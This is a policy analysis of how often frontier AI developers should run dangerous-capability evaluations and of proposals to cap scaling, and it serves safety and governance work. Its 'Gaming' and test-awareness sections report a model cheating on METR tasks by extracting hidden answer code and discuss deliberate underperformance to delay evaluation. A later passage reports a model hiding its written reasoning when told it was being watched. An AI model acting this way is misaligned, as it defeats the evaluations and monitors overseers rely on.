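The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it must carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market and run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout the model's life.

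Under the code, each developer chooses and justifies its own trigger points. The code suggests basing them on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development or the number of users with access. A developer could therefore adopt a 4x trigger, test at fixed dates, or test before each new stage of training.

Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must update the report when they have reason to think its case for safety no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. This maximum interval is similar to the one in Anthropic's policy, but it applies to models on the market. During training, the schedule depends on the trigger points the developer has chosen.

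#### California and New York

California's law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. By the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. This reporting requirement applies to each such release, regardless of how much effective compute has grown since the previous one.

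The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. In 2024, Anthropic found three months too short for comprehensive testing. But the law requires a summary of assessments, so a developer can meet the deadline without repeating every test.

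New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. Its best-known deadline gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. These deadlines help authorities respond to harm, but they don't set when developers should test for dangerous capabilities that haven't yet caused any.

In both states, the timing of evaluations depends more on a company's published framework than on the statute. A developer that commits in its framework to evaluations at every 4x increase in effective compute is legally required to follow that schedule, at least until it changes the text. It would have a much weaker duty if it had written only "regularly". Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague, and a minimum frequency set by law would remove it.

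Amodei has proposed earlier deadlines for risk assessments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes risk assessments and mandatory testing among five principles for legislation. According to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Diario TI's Spanish-language report on the essay, he wants developers to assess a new frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. Under his proposal, regulators could block any of these steps if the risk were unacceptable.

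A regulator can identify these events without measuring effective compute. They would cover internal use, which may begin months before a release. But an assessment at the start of training has to rely on forecasts, because the model does not exist yet, and the next assessment would come only when staff begin to use the model. For a run that ends at many times the effective compute of the previous model, the law would still need a trigger between those two points.

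## Choosing between compute, calendar and capability triggers

The assessments Amodei proposes would not include a test in the middle of a long training run. A compute, calendar or capability trigger could add one, but each responds differently to different kinds of progress. The table compares the three in five situations, assuming a compute trigger of 4x, a calendar trigger of six months, and a capability trigger based on a quick benchmark.

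A trigger is late if it fires after a full evaluation is due, which here means after effective compute, including post-training, has grown fourfold since the last one. In the steady case, effective compute grows 35x a year, Anthropic's figure. The sudden algorithmic gain multiplies it by 5, and the post-training gain multiplies it by 10. If the frontier stalls, nothing improves. If AI speeds up research, progress is 1.9 times as fast as in the steady case.

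| Situation | Evaluation due | 4x trigger, pretraining only | 4x trigger, post-training included | Six-month calendar | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | After 4.7 months | Late (6.7 months) | On time | Late (6 months) | On time |
| Sudden algorithmic gain | At once | On time | On time | Up to 6 months late | On time |
| Post-training gain alone | At once | Never fires | On time | Up to 6 months late | On time if the quick test uses the new method |
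| Stalled frontier | Not due | Never fires | Never fires | Early (every 6 months) | Never fires |
| AI speeds up research | After 2.5 months | Late (3.5 months) | On time | Late (6 months) | On time until scores near the maximum |

(Own calculations.)

The trigger that includes post-training does well in every row because the target uses the same measure. No developer has published a reliable way to measure this, so the result is weak evidence of how such a rule would perform in practice. The results in the capability column are also optimistic because they assume a benchmark that rises in step with effective compute. How well the calendar trigger performs depends on the growth rate. At 10x a year, a six-month trigger would prompt evaluations before they were due.

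### When progress speeds up or slows down

AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR's overall estimate has a wider range, from 1.3 to 3, and METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caution that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

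If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a 1.9x speed-up means that effective compute grows about 860x a year instead of 35x. A 4x trigger would then fire every 2.5 months, while with evaluations every six months, effective compute would grow 29x between them (own arithmetic). A trigger based on raw FLOP would not fire sooner, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Physical compute grows 4.2x a year, so it takes almost a year to grow fourfold, however quickly methods improve.

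The best guide to slowdowns is the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It predicts METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. It assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve through experiments that themselves use compute. Under these assumptions, if compute takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon. A trigger set at a 4x increase in effective compute would fire half as often, as it should, while a calendar trigger would keep to the same dates and test models that had changed less since the last evaluation.

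The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems improve algorithms without more hardware, so it does not cover the last row of the table. It is still useful for converting compute into task length. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that task length rises with roughly the 0.45 power of training compute when the algorithms stay the same, so quadrupling compute makes the tasks about 1.9 times as long (own arithmetic). This conversion is rough because their supporting test used only two families of open models, and the curve seemed to flatten for the largest ones.

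In a complete stall, the calendar trigger still requires tests of a model that has not changed. These tests have some value. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that better scaffolding or new attack methods can make safeguards inadequate even if a model's own capabilities stay constant.

Stalls in FLOP alone are more dangerous, because models can keep improving while FLOP stays flat. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than 3 times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A 4x trigger that counted FLOP from GPT-4 would not have fired for any of those models.

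### The case for a compute trigger

A compute trigger that includes better methods fires more often when progress speeds up, without anyone having to notice the change and rewrite the policy. It can also fire during a training run. The 90-day run described earlier reaches 4x on day 22. An evaluation date that recurs every six months would fall within a run of that length only about half the time (own arithmetic).

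The main fault of an effective-compute trigger is that it depends on a measurement that the developer makes and outsiders cannot repeat. A different baseline or test set can change whether the result crosses the 4x threshold. Counting only the FLOP of the final run would be easier to check, but it leaves out the research behind that run, including the experiments that produce better algorithms. Experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

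An outside auditor could check the measurement if the developer gave it access. Such access is possible, since METR saw data on training, compute and unreleased models at Anthropic. The public saw much less because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

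Secrecy is less of an obstacle for a 4x trigger than for a study of what drives progress. The auditor would only have to publish whether the model had passed 4x, which reveals little about how the developer achieved the increase.

### Two models that a compute trigger could miss

#### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, did not reach the 4x trigger, according to an addendum to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*. Yet it outperformed Anthropic's previous best model, Claude 3 Opus, at lower cost. In an internal test of fixing bugs or adding features in an open-source codebase, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 per cent of the problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 38 per cent. That 26-point gain was larger than the 17-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and the next model down in its family.

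The addendum does not give the multiple that Anthropic calculated, so the reason is uncertain. The measure may have missed gains from post-training, which would call for a better measure, or 4x may have been too large a step for this skill, which would call for a smaller multiple. Either way, the internal test on which the score jumped was close to a dangerous-capability evaluation, because Anthropic used similar coding problems to judge whether the model could act autonomously.

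Anthropic tested the model anyway, checking whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act autonomously. The company said it still had a lot to learn about the "ideal cadences" for such tests. The UK's AI Safety Institute also examined a near-final version. The model stayed below all of Anthropic's alarm thresholds, so the gap in the rule did no harm.

But Anthropic said its policy did not formally require this testing. A less careful developer with the same trigger could have skipped it, at least until the next calendar date. Under the 2023 policy, that date was never more than three months away, which is a good argument for having both triggers.

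#### GPT-5

Training compute fell with GPT-5. Epoch AI attributes this to new reasoning techniques that made extra post-training unusually productive. In its rough illustration, the older approach spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, and the newer approach reaches the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. A rule based on training compute would record a ninefold fall between these two equally capable models (own arithmetic).

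By contrast, tmychow notes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5 used about 10 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. A 4x trigger would have required a full evaluation of GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, but not of GPT-5, which was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

How much this would have mattered depends on which model was tested last. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 before GPT-5. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). GPT-5's time horizon is about 1.5 times as long, which corresponds to about 2.4 times the effective compute under Whitfill and colleagues' conversion (own arithmetic). If OpenAI had fully evaluated o3, even a perfect 4x trigger might not have fired for GPT-5. If the last full evaluation had been of GPT-4.5, a rule that excluded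 post-training would have left out all the gains from reasoning techniques.

A calendar trigger would have worked reasonably well here. A six-month interval starting at GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 would have ended in August, the month GPT-5 came out, though it would have been a matter of luck whether the test came before or after the release.

FLOP counts may capture more of the progress from post-training in future. If post-training starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites, it catches up with pretraining in eight months (own arithmetic). At that point, tripling post-training compute doubles the total FLOP count. The count would still leave out any gain from using that compute more efficiently.

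### The case for a calendar trigger

Anyone can tell whether a developer has missed a fixed evaluation date. This matters because the wording of most safety policies leaves so much to the developer's discretion that outsiders struggle to tell whether it has kept its commitments, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found. Evaluating on fixed dates also covers capability gains that no one has managed to measure, including the post-training gains that a loss-based trigger would miss.

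Testers can also plan for a calendar trigger. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks to test its ability to do AI research. An outside organisation can more easily keep staff free for two weeks in March and September than for two weeks whenever a training run reaches 4x.

Calendar triggers do not respond to the pace of progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original time-horizon chart showed task length doubling every four months. At that pace, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between evaluations held six months apart. If the best model at one evaluation could handle 10-hour tasks, the best model at the next could handle tasks of about 28 hours.

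From 2019 to 2025, task length doubled about every seven months, so it grew only 1.8-fold in six months. It now grows 2.8-fold in six months, so a developer would have to test every 3.4 months to keep the increase between evaluations at 1.8-fold. By Whitfill and colleagues' conversion, the 2.8-fold increase corresponds to a tenfold rise in effective compute, and a trigger set at a 4x rise in effective compute would fire every 3.6 months (own arithmetic).

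In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes that charts such as METR's reflect practical work, arguing that they favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of research task that its models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

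If he is right, research ability improves less in six months than the 2.8 figure suggests. This is only partly reassuring for dangerous-capability tests, because hacking is more like the clear-cut tasks than like research. An attacker can often tell at once whether a break-in has worked.

A developer can respond to faster progress by shortening the interval between evaluations, but Anthropic lengthened its own in 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. A developer can also keep the schedule and enlarge the safety buffer. Shah and colleagues note that developers set buffers either in effective compute or in months. A buffer in months suits a calendar trigger, but it still requires a forecast of how much a model will improve in that time. If the forecast is too low, the buffer will be too small.

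### Capability triggers

Larsen, who objects to effective compute, proposes that developers run a simple benchmark often and start the thorough evaluations after every 5 per cent improvement, rather than test after every doubling of it. He thinks this would be clearer and would cope better with changes in how developers build models. He expects the benchmarks to cost little to run.

Whether Larsen's rule triggers a full evaluation can depend on which benchmark the developer picks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 9 percentage points over Claude 3 Opus on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11 on a set of competition maths problems, but only about 2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that Larsen also suggests. If his 5 per cent means percentage points, the rule would have triggered a full evaluation if the developer used GPQA, but not if it used MMLU (own arithmetic).

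#### Saturation

The gain on MMLU was small because Claude 3 Opus already scored about 87 per cent, which left little room for improvement. As scores approach the maximum, a capability trigger fires less often, even if the models keep improving. A developer has to replace the benchmark before this happens and run the old and new ones side by side for a while to compare models across the change.

Models can quickly approach the maximum score on new benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with one set of supporting software and 62.7 per cent with a neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A change of software alone could therefore shift the score by more than seven times the amount needed to set off a 5-point trigger, and a developer that tested only with the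 neutral software might miss capabilities that a determined user could draw out.

Time horizons have no maximum score, but testers need ever longer tasks to measure them. METR added longer tasks in November 2026, along with some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A trigger based on coding problems would fire when models improve at coding but could miss a sudden improvement in judgement.

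#### Gaming

A developer that wants to avoid a full evaluation can choose a benchmark on which its models improve slowly, or train them less on the skills the benchmark measures. Models can also distort the score by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

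When a test score serves as a trigger, it is safer to count a successful cheat as a success. Testers use the score only to decide whether to look more closely, and a model breaking into its own test is a good reason to do so.

#### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on its models' behaviour, but considered the trend worth watching closely. Deliberate underperformance would undermine a capability trigger more than a compute or calendar trigger, because a model could not change the date or the amount of compute used to train it. But by doing badly on the quick benchmark, it could postpone the full evaluation, in which experts might have discovered the underperformance.

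Despite these faults, cheap tests are a sensible start for smaller companies. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers behind the frontier, begins with low-cost evaluations and includes a threshold of general capability. These developers have little reason to run a full set of tests while their models are far less capable than models that others have already found safe. Frontier developers can't make that comparison, so they should treat a quick benchmark only as a reason to test sooner, and never use it to justify a delay.

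### Testing before first internal use

Some developers and laws tie tests to events, most often a model's release, which has a clear date. But the fastest progress now happens in models that only the developer's staff can use. According to The Indian Express, the unreleased Anthropic models that METR studied had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could plausibly argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. Adding the more recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

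A test before first internal use would take place before staff rely on the model to write code or help build its successor. The policy has to define "use" carefully, because testing a model requires running it. One workable definition is any task done for a purpose other than studying that model. This would include a trial by a few engineers, which a developer might otherwise call testing.

Time is the main difficulty. If each of Anthropic's three models had needed a six-week evaluation before anyone could use it, the tests would have filled the whole period from July to October (own arithmetic). A developer under competitive pressure would soon shorten them. A more realistic rule would require a one- to two-week test before internal use, restrict what the model may do until the full evaluation is complete, and reserve the full evaluation for models that have improved enough to set off another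 trigger.

Events also miss gradual change, since a company can improve a model through many small updates without a new release.

### Whichever comes first

Each trigger fails in situations where another works, so a developer should use them together. Under a combined rule, a full evaluation is due as soon as any one of these conditions applies:

1. Effective compute has grown fourfold since the last full evaluation, including during a training run. A fourfold rise in FLOP counts even if the developer's own estimate of effective compute is lower.
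2. Six months have passed since the last full evaluation.
3. The score on any of several quick benchmarks has risen by a set amount.
4. The developer is about to release a model that has not had a full evaluation.

A shorter test comes before a model's first internal use. Anthropic's 2023 policy already combined the compute and calendar conditions. The benchmark condition would have triggered an evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the release condition would have triggered one for GPT-5.

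Combining triggers requires more testing, because the developer has to respond to the false alarms of each one. At steady growth of 35x a year, the 4x condition alone requires about two and a half evaluations a year, and releases may add several more. A noisy benchmark could also trigger unnecessary evaluations. The developer can reduce these by repeating the quick test before acting on a surprising score, since that takes days and a full evaluation takes weeks.

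#### Choices the rule leaves open

The policy must specify which tests restart the count of effective compute growth, and only a full evaluation should. Suppose a developer gives a model a light test because it has only 3 times the effective compute of the last fully evaluated model, and then trains a second model with 3 times the effective compute of the first. If the light test restarted the count, the second model would also fall below the 4x threshold, despite having 9 times the effective compute of the last fully evaluated model (own arithmetic).

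The policy must also state whether the six months are measured between the starts of successive evaluations or between their results, and whether training continues while an evaluation is overdue. If training continues, missing the deadline has no consequence for the developer, and the safety buffer has to cover the delay.

A six-month calendar trigger and a 4x compute trigger made more sense together when effective compute grew fourfold in about six months. If METR's estimate of the recent speed-up is roughly right, the calendar trigger will seldom fire first at Anthropic. It would then mainly protect against faulty measurements of effective compute, and a three-month trigger would do that better than a six-month one.

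#### Signs that the rule is failing

The clearest sign that the gap between tests was too large is a full evaluation that finds a model already past an alarm threshold when the previous evaluation found nothing close to it. This holds whatever the triggers had shown.

Outsiders may also discover only later that a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review 113 days after that date (own arithmetic), and a warning that late leaves little time to prepare.

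Informed people still disagree about whether Anthropic has met its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. More frequent tests will not settle this kind of disagreement until the developer defines the threshold more precisely.

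Comparing a model's test scores with predictions gives an earlier warning that a trigger may need review. After the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one critic of the 4x rule suggested that Anthropic should commit to reviewing the trigger if a model scored at least 10 per cent higher on a dangerous-capability test than the company's main measure had predicted. This check takes little work, and it would have shown whether Anthropic had expected the jump from 38 to 64 per cent.

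Forecasts of the growth rate need the same check. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the figure at 1.5 or more, and six weeks later METR's estimate was about 2. A developer that based its testing interval on the lowest of these figures would be testing too rarely by the end of the year, so developers should recalculate the interval after every full evaluation.

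## Proposals to cap the pace of scaling

A developer would have less need to keep re-estimating its growth rate if a law or an agreement limited that rate. Some proposals cap the rate of growth, others cap the level reached, and the newest restrict the inputs to AI research, such as the chips a company may use for it. News reports up to 3 December 2026 describe no binding rate cap in force anywhere.

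Amodei brought the idea to wide attention in September 2026 with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, he asked AI companies to slow down until safety research could catch up, beginning with independent evaluators inside each company. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call the same day. The call was for coordination and did not propose a specific cap. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one yet knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out.

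### Caps on the growth rate

The 2023 blog post *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes the most precise rate cap. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the target allows the largest training runs to grow by 58 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months. At the time, they were growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year. Over a decade, the target permits a 100-fold increase, compared with 100,000-fold if that trend had continued.

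The post suggests measuring growth by an "effective training footprint". This counts the FLOP used in training, including the compute behind any pretrained model the developer builds on, and, like effective compute, adjusts for major new methods. The proposed limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and rises to 10²⁵ in 2027 and 10²⁶ in 2032. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would not have been allowed until March 2029. The largest runs of 2026 are at least 16 times that year's limit, before any adjustment for better methods (own arithmetic).

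That adjustment makes the target much stricter than it looks. If methods improve threefold a year and the footprint can grow by no more than 1.58-fold, physical compute has to shrink by almost half every year (own arithmetic).

One commenter objected that a limit below the rate of hardware growth would leave a growing stock of unused computing power, which someone could use to rush ahead. The reply was that chip density doubles every two years under Moore's law, so the target is already faster. This answers the objection only if the cap counts FLOP rather than the footprint.

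The post deliberately proposes no enforcement. It compares the target to the 2°C climate goal, which gave people who favored different policies a shared goal. Another commenter thought few would accept a ceiling below GPT-4, because every developer without such a model would be second-class until 2029. The reply was that a fixed date in the past gives nobody a reason to delay negotiations. That is a fair point about bargaining, but the 2022 baseline would now put the largest existing models far over the limit, so a workable rate cap would need a later starting point.

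Also in 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that governments might limit how fast the effective training compute of frontier models grows. He thought this would help society adapt more smoothly and reduce the risk of surprises. He offered it as one example of what regulators could do, and did not specify a rate or a way to enforce it.

Christiano also described the main danger of stopping outright. If Western countries paused large training runs but not chip production, developers might catch up faster later, with more hardware, and some development would move to countries with laxer rules. A rate cap reduces the later catch-up because it lets models keep improving, but it does nothing to limit the move abroad unless other countries adopt it too.

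### A limit based on perplexity

A level cap lets developers move as fast as they like up to the limit. In an essay published for OpenAI in November 2026, Pachocki proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for warning signs in the reasoning that a model writes down. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives one good reason to want a successor: it reports that OpenAI's Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading.

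Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not propose that range as the limit. Going from 0.76, the level of a recent OpenAI model, to 0.70 could take anywhere from 2.4x to 190x more effective compute by this report's own arithmetic, depending on the loss floor and the exponent.

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, points out that Pachocki's proposal specifies neither the first limit nor the safety milestone that would have to accompany it, and that nobody has said who would verify compliance. According to Reuters, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry should seek agreement on common limits, but his support does not make the proposal company policy.

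Other laboratories have responded cautiously. Microsoft published a comparable loss, which does not commit it to a limit. By early December, no other laboratory was reported to have agreed to one. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

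Amodei's second essay, published the same day, proposes a different kind of level cap. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants the authorities to be able to stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the corresponding safety and security standards. In his version, the regulator would verify compliance, but someone would still have to define the levels and the standards.

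#### Comparing and gaming the measure

Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a naive comparison would therefore place them closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two equally good models process the same passage. One splits it into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and the other into 125 tokens with an average loss of 0.64. The total loss is 80 in both cases, but only the second model would appear to have passed a limit of 0.70 per token (own arithmetic).

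OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that it is easy, since dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the passage removes the difference. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that it is inconsiderate for a company that wants a common rule to leave its competitors to explain why the first draft is unfair to them.

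Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the capabilities it cares about, for example by holding some code back from pretraining and adding it in a later stage. Pachocki himself notes that new methods can blur the line between stages of training. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most measures unless a developer sabotages it on purpose, but a binding limit would give developers a reason to do so.

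A limit on pretraining would also leave post-training unrestricted. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and his phrase "and other measurements" allows for a second limit on post-training.

Larsen, in *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, concludes that the proposal may be incomplete and open to gaming, and that it would let unused progress build up. He still thinks it would be good on balance. He would support it much more strongly if it came with limits on research compute and delays before companies use new models internally. These measures would slow the accumulation of unused methods, restrain progress outside pretraining, and give regulators something to check besides perplexity.

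### Would a cap only store up a later jump?

The unused progress that worries Larsen is called overhang. It is the most common objection to caps on training, and it works as follows:

1. A law freezes the effective compute of the largest models.
2. Manufacturers keep making more and better chips, so a training run of any given size becomes cheaper.
3. Researchers keep improving their methods on smaller models, so a given performance takes less compute.
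4. The law expires, or a developer breaks it, and the developer combines the new chips and methods in one much larger step than it would otherwise have taken.

If effective compute could grow by a factor of g each year and the law allows only c, then after t years developers could train models with (g/c)^t times the permitted effective compute. If the possible growth rate is 12x a year, roughly Anthropic's figure for compute and algorithms together, a freeze would make this gap 12x after one year and 144x after two. A cap of 3x a year would make it 4x and 16x (own arithmetic). A rate cap therefore leaves a much smaller gap than a freeze, but the gap still widens for as long as the cap keeps growth below the rate it would otherwise reach.

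A short pause could even leave less time when it matters most. The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* considers a six-month pause that ends well before models become dangerous. Progress then rebounds, and if this happens during the "critical window" when preparation is most useful, society passes through that window faster than it would have without the pause.

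A large overhang also makes a cap harder to enforce. As the forbidden models become cheaper to train, more companies and countries can afford them, and a developer that breaks the rule gains a bigger advantage.

#### Reasons to expect a smaller jump

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and they can then catch up to where they would have been without it. If the cap remains in force and developers cannot evade it, there is no jump, however large the overhang.

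Progress is also unlikely to catch up fully after a cap is lifted. Developers learn from each large run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better for a team that did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue and investment and help with research, and a cap delays all of these. In the formula, g would be lower under the cap than without it. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest algorithmic gains depend on scale also suggests that catch-up would be incomplete. AI Impacts thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between full catch-up and none, and doubts that any historical parallel is close enough to settle the question.

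A cap could also slow hardware progress. If it lasted for years, demand for chips could fall, and chip makers would make less progress because they improve partly by producing in volume. A six-month pause would be too short to have this effect, and even a long cap might not have it if AI companies remain as short of chips as they are now.

Larsen accepts that nearly every proposal creates some overhang. The exceptions, which he calls relatively extreme, permanently limit or slow some resource, for instance by destroying part of the world's AI chips. He adds that once AI systems do much of the research, delaying the next model also slows the discovery of new methods, because the research continues with a weaker model.

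The objection is therefore strongest against a short freeze with a fixed end date. It is weaker against a ceiling that rises gradually, which AI Impacts and the blog post both describe as preferable to one that ends abruptly.

### Limits on research compute

Because much of the overhang comes from research, some proposals restrict research directly. In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, proposed that the US government require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The group, to which Larsen belongs, assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would.

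Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the group would require companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. Companies might keep their most relevant methods out of the published work, so the group suggests starting at about 5 per cent and raising the share once the rules work.

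Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the customer share. They would also have to watch for outside firms that use a company's models to generate training data and sell it back to the company. To close this loophole, the group proposes that companies agree not to buy such data or train on material from their customers.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and a cap would limit the share for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year. They think this is probably too short a delay to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year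 to set up something more durable.

Limiting the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities research does not cap the growth rate of that compute, because the company's total can still grow. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts this share from 64 to 15 per cent, which reduces its research compute by a factor of 4.3. If its total compute grows 3.3x a year, the rate estimated earlier for OpenAI's stock of chips, its research compute returns to the old level after about 15 months and then continues to rise (this report's calculation).

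The blog post on slowdowns instead proposes a cap on the compute each company may use for research in a year, with a progressive tax just below the cap. It also proposes a limit on single training runs, so that a company could not use its whole allowance on one model. Limiting only final training runs would leave most research compute unrestricted, since these runs use only about a tenth of it, according to an estimate for one company in one year. Companies could earn a higher allowance by showing that they can manage faster progress safely.

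Compute use is in one respect easier to verify than perplexity, because companies already track what their chips are doing. But a slowdown would give them strong reasons to mislabel research as serving customers or safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026), on the proposal's website, concede that basic logging is not robust enough, but argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for research could be using 21 per cent (own arithmetic).

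#### The China objection

Limits on US companies might let Chinese ones overtake them. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the US could speed up again.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches similar figures. It estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American frontier so closely. It concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates support a temporary slowdown by the US alone. A cap intended to last many years would need China's participation, or at least a slowdown there too.

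### Waiting periods for new models

As an alternative to compute shares, the AI Futures Project also proposes letting companies use AI models for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after the models finish training. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve the next generation, and would let the responsible agency extend the wait. Anthropic's 14-day trial is a much shorter version of the same idea.

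The table shows how far a frontier model could advance beyond the one available for research in each period if effective compute kept growing 35x a year (own calculations). The wait is meant to slow that growth, so the figures for longer periods are probably too high.

| Waiting period | Source | Growth during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's trial | 1.15x |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposed law | 1.8x to 2.4x |
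| 9 months | AI Futures Project | 14x |

Two weeks hardly changes the tools available for building a model's successor. Nine months would change them considerably.

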